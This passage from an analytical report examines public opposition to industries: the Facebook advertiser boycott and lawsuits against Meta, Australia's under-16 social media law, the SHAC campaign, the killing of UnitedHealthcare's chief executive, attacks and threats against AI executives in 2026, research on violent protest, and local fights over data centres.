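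The experiment on this trap did not cover Facebook, whose users are older. Habit probably kept some of them there as well. In an experiment before the 2018 US elections, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that they used it about a fifth less afterwards. Many who drifted away also moved to Instagram, so the company kept them. Still, the trap explains why the campaign to delete Facebook had so little effect. Each person was asked to give up Facebook, but the benefit depended on nearly everyone else leaving too. A later experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found that people valued rival social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. A law can move a whole group of users together, which campaigns aimed at individuals seldom do.

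### Advertisers and the 2020 boycott

Advertisers looked like a more promising target than users, because they provide nearly all of Facebook's income and have brands to protect. King's (2008) study of earlier boycotts, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, suggests when such pressure succeeds. It covered boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and only a minority of the companies gave way. Companies conceded more often when the boycott attracted a lot of media coverage and when their sales or reputation had recently declined. Coverage had the most effect on companies whose reputation was already slipping, so boycotters could win without reducing sales much themselves.

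King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied how investors reacted to several hundred protests against American companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price in the days around the protest with the price expected from movements in the wider market. The shares typically fell by 0.4% to 1%. The losses were larger when a protest concerned workers or consumers and when it received more coverage. They were smaller for companies that had already received heavy press coverage, perhaps because investors had other information to go on.

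Both studies relied on newspaper reports, which miss small protests and quiet concessions. Their findings therefore apply to public conflicts, such as the one over Facebook.

Facebook met two of King's conditions in 2020. The boycott was in the news for weeks, and the company's reputation had suffered since Cambridge Analytica. But its sales were growing, and after years of heavy coverage, investors learned little from another bad story. The shares fell 8% on 26 June, the day Unilever announced its pause, far more than King and Soule would predict. However, the American market also fell more than 2% that day, and Facebook's shares had regained the loss by 6 July.

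The boycott was also too small to do Facebook much financial harm. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, whereas campaigners against GM food had only a few supermarket chains to persuade. Most of the advertisers were small businesses that depended on Facebook to find customers. Facebook said that its 100 largest advertisers brought in 16% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020, or about $1 billion a month. If all 100 had stopped advertising for the whole of July, Facebook would have lost a little over 1% of its revenue for the year. The actual loss was smaller because many of them kept advertising, and because Facebook sells its advertising by auction, so other bidders filled the space at a slightly lower price.

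Facebook made some concessions, agreeing to outside audits of its figures on hate speech, creating a senior post for civil rights and beginning to label some posts by politicians that broke its rules. The boycott had some success by King's standard, which counts partial concessions. It is hard to credit the boycott with all of these changes, since Facebook had commissioned a civil rights audit two years earlier. The organisers had wanted much more, and called their July meeting with Zuckerberg a disappointment. Investors could not force further changes either, because Zuckerberg controlled more than half of the shareholder votes.

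### From Congress to the courts

American politicians were angry with Facebook for years without passing much law. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, lists what Congress failed to produce after it began questioning Zuckerberg in 2018, including a comprehensive privacy law and new antitrust legislation. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the bill has not become law. Newton attributes the failure to members of Congress treating privacy, propaganda, bullying and monopoly as one problem, so that they never agreed on what would make social media safe. Some states did pass laws, but in 2025 federal judges in Arkansas and Ohio ruled on free-speech grounds against those that required parents' consent for a child's account.

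The Haugen documents had more influence on state attorneys general. In November 2021 a bipartisan group of them announced an investigation of Instagram, citing Meta's own research. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in federal and state courts. They alleged that Meta had designed its products to be addictive to children while assuring the public that its products were safe, and had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023).

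The main legal obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for families and states avoided it by suing over the design of the apps rather than the posts. A plaintiff could argue that an endless feed or autoplaying videos harmed a child regardless of the content. This resembles a claim against the maker of a defective car and, like the tobacco lawsuits, it focuses on what the company knew.

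Two juries ruled against social media companies over harm to children in March 2026. In a case brought by the state of New Mexico, jurors found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety and set a penalty of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, according to Business Standard's *Meta challenges US jury verdict in teen social media addiction case*.

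Neither verdict is final. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the result or order a new trial, and that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. Google said that it would appeal too, and Meta has promised to appeal in New Mexico. Whether design can be separated from content is likely to be a central issue, because an endless feed can hardly harm anyone without the content it shows. The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly during the trial that the evidence had strayed into content. If higher courts agree with them, thousands of similar cases will become much weaker.

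The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and was settled in its second week. Meta, which denies the allegations, will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the sum "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow" in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

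A rough calculation supports her. Meta made a net profit of around $16 billion in the quarter before the settlement. If it pays $1.7 billion a year for ten years, each payment will be less than 3% of its annual profit at that rate. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments are worth about $10.4 billion today, or roughly two months' profit. But the settlement leaves most claims by families and other plaintiffs open, so the final cost could be much higher.

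### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further than any American state by setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parents had more influence there as voters than they had as customers. More than 100,000 people signed a parents' petition, newspapers owned by News Corp campaigned for a limit, and both main parties backed the law. Parliament passed it in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, judged that the law covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

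If social media is a trap of the kind Bursztyn and colleagues describe, a rule for a whole age group should work better than advice to each family, because no child would have to leave alone. Early results show some movement in that direction. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the law to 74.0% three months after it. The share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents also felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

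Most children nevertheless kept using the apps. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But children can watch without an account or borrow someone else's, and the share who used a restricted platform fell only from nearly 86% to just over 81%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who did not know it rose from less than a quarter to a third.

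Children could usually keep their accounts without much effort. Of those who still had one, about half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37% had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age. According to the regulator's count, reported by Social Media Today, platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026. That count is a poor measure of how many children left, because one child may hold several accounts and open new ones.

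A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia, which followed 408 adolescents, had similar results. More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months, as Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. This difference hints that the law may have prevented some increase, but the comparison is rough because the sample is small and teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older.

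Three months is too short to judge the effect on children's health. Most children in the official evaluation reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4% thought the restrictions had made no difference to them. Most were still using the apps, so these responses do not show whether leaving the apps would help.

Australia's government has since doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand documents. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected the regulator to sue Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Reddit is challenging its inclusion in the ban in the High Court. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have moved towards similar laws, before anyone could know whether Australia's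 would work.

The evidence of harm behind these laws is stronger than the evidence against GM food, but it remains disputed. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri et al., 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times from 2004 onwards and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The US National Academies reviewed the wider research in 2023 and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Both findings could be right if social media badly harms only a minority of young people.

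### What has changed in the products

Before the settlement, Meta had made some changes for teenagers. It stopped work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 in September 2021, two weeks after the first stories from Haugen's documents. Attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan, so the disclosures probably mattered more for the timing than for raising the issue. In September 2024 it began moving teenagers into accounts that were private by default, the day before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act. By then, most states had also sued Meta.

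The settlement goes further, and a court can enforce it. According to NPR, users under 18 will by default be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must stop showing how many likes minors' posts receive, remove cosmetic-surgery filters for minors, and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have access to the company and may report to the attorneys general. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This condition gives Meta some protection against losing teenagers to rivals with looser rules. eSafety also claims that the Australian law has had a wider influence, citing Google's plan for age checks in its Play app store.

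For adults, the product works much as it did in 2018. Meta still uses personal data to choose what people see and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Its revenue reached about $201 billion in 2025. Meta has reversed some of the changes that civil rights groups had sought in 2020. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, shortly before Trump, who had long accused it of censoring conservatives, returned to office. The company had changed its speech policies voluntarily, so it could change them back when a different group of critics had more power.

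Meta would probably not have accepted the new limits for teenagers in 2026 without public anger. No rival had adopted them, they reduce the time young people spend looking at advertisements, and the company had fought the states for almost three years. But anger alone had achieved little until a whistleblower supplied documents and the states had a legal theory that got round Section 230. The limits will apply only to users whom Meta recognises as minors. Meta has long barred children under 13, but many have got in by giving a false date of birth.

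## Violence and threats against executives, from animal testing to AI

A few opponents of some industries have used violence or threats against executives, and sometimes against anyone who did business with their companies. Researchers call the part of a movement that uses extreme tactics its radical flank, and this flank may help or harm the movement's moderates. Sustained campaigns of this kind are rare, but one of the longest nearly closed an animal-testing company in England.

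### Huntingdon Life Sciences and the firms that served it

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for client companies at laboratories in eastern England and New Jersey. In March 1997 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed undercover film of Huntingdon staff hitting beagles, and a court later convicted two workers of cruelty. In November 1999 activists set up Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) with the single aim of closing the company.

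Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, concentrated on the banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers that the company needed. Many supporters only wrote letters or demonstrated outside offices. Others damaged property, threatened employees and their families, or falsely accused them of crimes. In February 2001 masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. One of them went to prison for three years.

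Most of the firms that served Huntingdon had little reason to hold out. For example, a stockbroker that earned £50,000 a year from trading Huntingdon's shares would lose money on the business if guarding its staff cost £60,000. British supermarkets had made a similar calculation when they dropped GM soya, but they were afraid of losing customers, while a bank or broker had to worry that someone would hurt its employees.

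Intimidation was very effective against firms that could do without Huntingdon's business. In January 2001 Royal Bank of Scotland was about to withdraw a loan of roughly £22 million, and Huntingdon survived because Stephens, an Arkansas investment bank, refinanced the loan. Stephens pulled out the following year. The stockbrokers who made a market in Huntingdon's shares in London stopped doing so in 2001. Its insurance broker, Marsh, left in December 2002, and its auditor resigned soon afterwards. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange called off the company's listing on the day it was due to begin.

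### How the British and American governments responded

The British government came to treat Huntingdon's survival as a test of whether threats could close a lawful business. Drug companies had warned that they might move research abroad. In July 2001, when Huntingdon could not find a commercial bank, the Bank of England gave it an account. After Marsh left, the Department of Trade and Industry provided insurance. SHAC had identified services that Huntingdon depended on and that companies could be pressured to withdraw, but the state could supply the same services and had no commercial reason to stop.

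Parliament also passed an act in 2001 that gave police more power to move protesters away from people's homes and let company directors at risk of violence keep their addresses off the public register. An act of 2005 made it a crime to use unlawful acts or threats to make a firm break its contract with an animal research organisation, with a maximum sentence of five years. In May 2007 about 700 officers arrested 32 people in raids in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. In January 2009 a judge sentenced seven activists to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC disbanded in 2014.

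American prosecutors used a 1992 law protecting businesses that work with animals. In March 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted six activists and SHAC's American branch. The activists received sentences of one to six years. The case rested largely on how they had run the campaign and its website, and much less on attacks they had carried out themselves. That November Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which extended the protection to firms connected with these businesses, such as their banks and insurers. Civil liberties lawyers objected that the wording was broad enough to deter lawful protest.

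### What happened to animal research

In 2002 Huntingdon moved its parent company to the United States, where shareholders could more easily stay anonymous. Its revenue roughly doubled over the next six years, to about $240 million. Most of its clients stayed because regulators required animal tests before a company could try a new drug on people. They needed the service, while a bank could do without Huntingdon's account. Huntingdon's chairman took the company private in 2009. It became part of a larger group called Envigo in 2015, and the American laboratory company LabCorp bought the testing business in 2019.

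Animal research in Britain did not shrink either. Scientists carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and about 4.1 million in 2013, mainly because they were breeding more genetically modified mice. The number might have risen faster without the campaign, but there is no obvious comparison to test this.

Intimidation stopped some individual projects. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in January 2004, partly because of the cost of protecting it. A Staffordshire family that bred guinea pigs for research announced in 2005 that it would stop, after years of attacks that included the theft of a relative's remains from a churchyard. Oxford's main contractor for a new animal laboratory withdrew in 2004, but the university found another, obtained an injunction against protesters and opened the building in 2008. Opponents did best against a planned building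 or a family business, and neither loss stopped the work at other laboratories.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

Unlike SHAC's supporters, who spent years trying to close one company, the man who killed Brian Thompson acted alone. He shot Thompson, the chief executive of the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel on 4 December 2024. On 14 August 2026 Luigi Mangione, aged 28, admitted the killing in federal court (Scannell, Brown and del Valle, *What comes next after Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal charges*, 2026). He pleaded guilty to two counts of stalking resulting in death, each of which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

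New York State is prosecuting Mangione separately for murder, though a judge threw out its terrorism charges in September 2025. The state trial was due to start on 8 September 2026 but is on hold, according to Radar Online's *Luigi Mangione's Lawyers Make New Double Jeopardy Push* (2026). His lawyers argue that New York's double jeopardy law bars a second prosecution for the same act. Prosecutors reply that the two cases concern different offences. The judge will hear the arguments on 10 December, and the federal court is due to sentence him on 18 December.

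Most Americans condemned the killing, though many also blamed the industry. In an Emerson College poll that month, 68% of voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% acceptable. Among those aged 18 to 29, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable, but this group was small, so the figures could be off by several points. A survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults thought the killer bore a great deal or a moderate amount of responsibility for the death. About seven in ten said the same of insurers' refusals to pay for care. Respondents could blame both, so the second figure does not measure approval of the killing.

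### What health insurers changed

The day after the killing, the insurer Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield dropped a plan to limit how much anaesthesia time it would pay for in three states. Anaesthetists had been campaigning against the plan since mid-November, and officials in Connecticut and New York had objected to it. Many people online credited the gunman with the reversal, but Anthem might well have dropped the plan anyway. The killing drew far more attention to the dispute, and probably affected when Anthem gave in more than whether it did.

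A larger change came in June 2025, when about 50 insurers promised to require advance approval for fewer treatments (known as prior authorisation) and to decide requests faster. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal health insurance programmes, said at the announcement that there was "violence in the streets over these issues", which suggests that officials had the killing in mind. But insurers had other reasons to act. A federal rule of January 2024 already required many of them to decide faster from 2026, and UnitedHealthcare had begun cutting its list of treatments that needed approval in 2023. The industry had also made a similar promise in 2018, with disappointing results.

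In a lawsuit filed in May 2025, some UnitedHealth shareholders alleged that public anger after the killing had changed how the company treated patients, by keeping it from using the aggressive tactics it needed to meet its profit forecast. They also alleged that it had misled investors by standing by that forecast. UnitedHealth blamed the shortfall on patients using more care than it had expected. The shareholders' account is so far unproven, but if it is true, hostility after the killing made the insurer pay for more treatment for a time.

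Public anger about refused claims was widespread before December 2024, and doctors and regulators had spent years trying to limit prior authorisation. The killing may have brought some changes forward by months, but it did not change how American health insurance works. Insurers can still refuse claims and require prior authorisation.

### Attacks and threats over AI in 2026

In the first attack linked to AI, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, early on 6 April 2026, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Nobody was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers". Gibson had backed a disputed data centre in his district the week before, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. He said in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* that at least 15 shots were fired, while other reports give 13. Police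 had made no arrest when The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* covered the case later that month.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported that he was carrying a document warning of humanity's "impending extinction" through AI and threatening Altman.

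State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with offences including attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with firearms and explosives offences. In May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

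The case had not reached trial by mid-July, when PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026) wrongly described him as on trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from the court that on 8 July a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Ward told reporters on 8 July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

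Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. That is a much less serious offence than attempted murder. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, wrote that it was unclear whether the shot was related to Altman. Newspapers often counted the shot as a second attack on him, but the arrests do not support that.

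On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing the name of a senior executive. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to police records cited in The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. He did not attack anyone and was not arrested. Other threats in the same records came from a man who accused Anthropic of stealing his work and from a customer who wanted a refund. Neither complaint was about the dangers of AI or job losses.

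Liferaft, which scans the internet for threats on behalf of large companies, told the Journal that threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. The company sells protection against such threats, and online threats are a poor guide to how many people intend violence. The incidents of April 2026 were one alleged attempt on an executive's life by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic, one unsolved shooting, and several threats of varying seriousness. They show that some people hostile to AI might act on that hostility, but there are too few incidents to measure how widespread it is.

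### How protest groups and AI companies responded

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of AI's dangers, both condemned the attack on Altman's home, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. PauseAI told authorities that Moreno-Gama was not a member but had posted on its online forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Some people on social media were much more sympathetic to him, and a few compared him with Mangione. Moreno-Gama had written about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" before the attack, according to The Week's *AI*. This suggests that one attack can serve as a model for another, even in an unrelated industry.

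Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was justified and much of the criticism sincere, and asked for calmer language on all sides. He also said OpenAI had become a major platform and needed to act more predictably. A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some public talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences, and that companies should explain better how people would benefit (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, 2026).

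Industry leaders who had predicted heavy job losses began talking more about AI's benefits, according to The Wall Street Journal. Fear of attack was probably one reason, but a company that wants customers and friendly laws would have had good reason to stop predicting mass unemployment even without the attacks. In an NBC News poll published in March, before any of them, only 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI. Nolan points out that the companies had spent years calling their own technology dangerous, so Lehane's complaint applied to them as well as to their critics.

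Technology companies have also tightened security, and some executives now travel with armed guards. A security specialist told the Journal that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary employees from wearing company logos. One Anthropic security employee wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and soon grew to cover the founders, other senior executives and their families. The tightening began before the attacks of 2026. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, and OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place in November 2025 after a man threatened to attack them. None of the companies announced that it would build less capable models because of the violence, and the Journal found them pressing ahead.

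### What experiments find about violent protest

The number of firms that abandoned Huntingdon is a reason to doubt, at least for the short term, The New Republic's claim that violence is never "a politically effective tactic". Researchers can test how violence affects public support with experiments that show people the same protest with and without violence.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2018) ran an experiment with 800 Americans for *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* Participants read about a confrontation between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. The versions differed in who had used violence. When the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists did little to worsen readers' opinion of them, apparently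 because most readers already thought them unreasonable.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), the same researchers tested how one group's extreme tactics affect support for a peaceful group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. They gave every participant the same description of a moderate group, but varied the tactics and aims of a second group. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The extreme tactics made the moderates look less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more easily.

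The two studies' findings on whether violence helps a movement can be reconciled, because the studies measured support for different groups. In the first, violence reduced support for the violent group and increased support for its opponents, but there was no separate moderate group that could have gained. In the second, the moderates gained support, which could happen even if the violent group lost support. A firebombing could in principle make people both more sympathetic to an AI company and more willing to listen to a peaceful group that wants to regulate it. Neither study shows which effect would be larger or how long either would last, since participants gave their opinions just after reading a short text.

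Studies of real events disagree as well. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide that year's presidential election. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to fund public schools, a change that favoured the rioters' side. Both studies concern riots by many people with a widely understood grievance, which are quite different from one man's attack on a chief executive's home.

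Public support for peaceful AI groups depends heavily on whether people see them as separate from violent individuals. In the 2022 experiments, the moderates gained support because readers could tell them apart from the radicals. PauseAI's condemnation may help people make that distinction, but some commentators blamed everyone who says AI could cause human extinction for the attack on Altman. If most people came to agree, they would treat the peaceful groups more like the violent protesters in the 2018 experiment, and those groups would probably lose support.

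### Guards, secrecy and new crimes

Violence has changed companies' security spending, how openly they work and what the law punishes far more than it has changed the work that attackers object to. Security spending is the easiest of these to measure. UnitedHealth disclosed spending about $1.7 million on executive security for 2024. The share of technology companies in the S&P 500 that reported spending on executive protection rose from 26.8% in 2021 to 38.1% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Equilar in The Wall Street Journal.

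Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, increased its security spending by 150% in 2025, to nearly $3 million. The software company Oracle spent $5.6 million, up from $3 million, most of it on guarding the home of its co-founder, Larry Ellison. These increases came before the AI attacks of April 2026. Thompson's death probably contributed to them, as did wider political violence, including the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both sums are tiny for companies of this size. Oracle's was about 0.01% of its revenue, which is too little to give it a financial reason to change its business.

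Companies have become less open, which makes it harder for shareholders, journalists and campaigners who have never threatened anyone to learn who runs a company or to question its executives in person. After Thompson's death, several health insurers took their executives' names and photographs off their websites, and one, Centene, held its investor meeting online instead of in person. Britain first allowed company directors facing threats to keep their home addresses off the public register, and since 2009 all directors have had that right.

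An Anthropic spokesman told the Journal that the company tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice when someone is becoming more dangerous, and that it already knew of several people involved in incidents it had reported to police. In September 2026 Krištopaitytė, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, claimed that the company was building a system to monitor activists and that it listed activism as a "global threat". That claim is unconfirmed and goes well beyond what the spokesman described. A system that monitored activists in general would cover thousands of people who have only marched or signed a petition, far more than the few who threaten staff.

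## Data centres: local opposition to the buildings AI needs

Residents who go to planning meetings have stopped some of the data centres that AI needs, while attacks and threats against AI executives have not slowed the companies down. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A company can sell its model all over the world, but it has to put the computers somewhere, and the people who live there can vote, sue and speak at hearings.

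By one count, developers in the United States cancelled at least $260 billion of data centre projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition. Yet developers started building about twice as much capacity in the latest 12 months as in the previous 12. Both figures can be right because opponents have mostly stopped projects that developers had announced but not started building.

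### What a developer needs from a town

A developer first needs land, which is often zoned for farming or housing. Changing the zoning usually requires a vote of the elected city council or county board, after a public hearing and advice from a planning commission. The electricity utility has to connect the site, which can mean building a new substation and power lines that need their own approvals. Many sites draw cooling water from the local supply, and state environmental agencies issue permits for gas turbines and backup generators.

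Developers also seek tax relief from towns, counties or states. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost close to $3.3 billion.

Opponents can use any of these to hold up a project, and local authorities control most of them. Even a supportive White House therefore has limited control over delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first national survey of the opposition.

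### How Peculiar, Missouri, refused a project

In 2024 a company called Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City. Organised opposition began in June, and residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, which objected to the look of the buildings, the noise and the likely effect on house prices. At this stage the planning commission could advise against the project and the elected Board of Aldermen could reject it. In August the aldermen sent the proposal back to the planners. On 3 October the commission announced an ordinance that removed data centres from the city's zoning code two weeks later, which left no zone where Diode could build one.

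If the aldermen had approved the project, opponents would have had several more chances to stop it, including by voting the aldermen out of office. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data centre (Michigan Public, *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, 2026). Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million project the next month. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board reopened the previous board's agreement with Amazon.

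Opponents can also sue, as they have over a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia. Residents of the Bren Mar district of Fairfax County, Virginia, failed to stop the county's initial approval of a data centre, so they began opposing the substation and transmission lines it would need.

In some states, residents can petition for a public vote on data centres. In Janesville, Wisconsin, Viridian Partners proposed an 11-building, $8 billion campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. Campaigners sought to require voter approval for any project there costing more than $450 million. They needed 3,915 signatures, and the city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). The council then put the proposal on the November ballot. Business groups have tried to stop such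 votes. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the judge let a referendum go ahead but warned that the result might not stand.

Opponents of a data centre may need to win at only one stage to stop it, but they still often lose. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after a local vote against it, according to Fortune (2026). Fort Worth's city council approved a $750 million campus after its zoning commission narrowly voted against it.

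### Blocked, delayed and cancelled

Most published figures on the opposition come from two organisations that count different things. Data Center Watch, run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if a lawsuit, a longer review or local resistance has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap Pro, the paid data service of the energy news site Heatmap, monitors officials, filings and local media. It publishes figures for cancelled projects, which are roughly those Data Center Watch would call blocked, and leaves out delays.

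| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 6 projects |
| 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 gigawatts |
| January–March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | More than 20 projects |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | About $130 billion for the whole half-year |
| July–September 2026 | – | About $130 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. Heatmap's 2025 count appeared in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and its dollar figures appeared in Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch's quarterly totals should not be added together, because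 they may count the same project more than once if a long dispute delays it in several quarters.

A few large projects can dominate these totals. In its first report, covering roughly the two years to March 2025, Data Center Watch found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. One project accounted for $14 billion of the blocked total. The developer, Tract, withdrew it from the Buckeye area of Arizona in May 2024, then three months later announced a similar one nearby with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked even though Tract had only moved. The Prince William development made up more than half of the delayed total.

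Other counts for the third quarter of 2026 are lower than Heatmap's. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap believes its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoria.

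These figures may also overstate what opponents achieved. Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation and market conditions affect the same projects, so it is too simple to blame delays on opposition alone. Both organisations sell companies information about opposition, so they benefit when the risk looks serious. The growth in opposition is easier to believe than any single total, because all three counts show a steep rise since 2024 or 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups Data Center Watch could find rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

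### Comparing cancelled projects with spending

Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion for cancelled projects would have been spent over several years. If the projects would have taken five years to build, they represent about $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of 2026 spending. Dividing the full $260 billion by one year's spending gives about 33%, which overstates the share.

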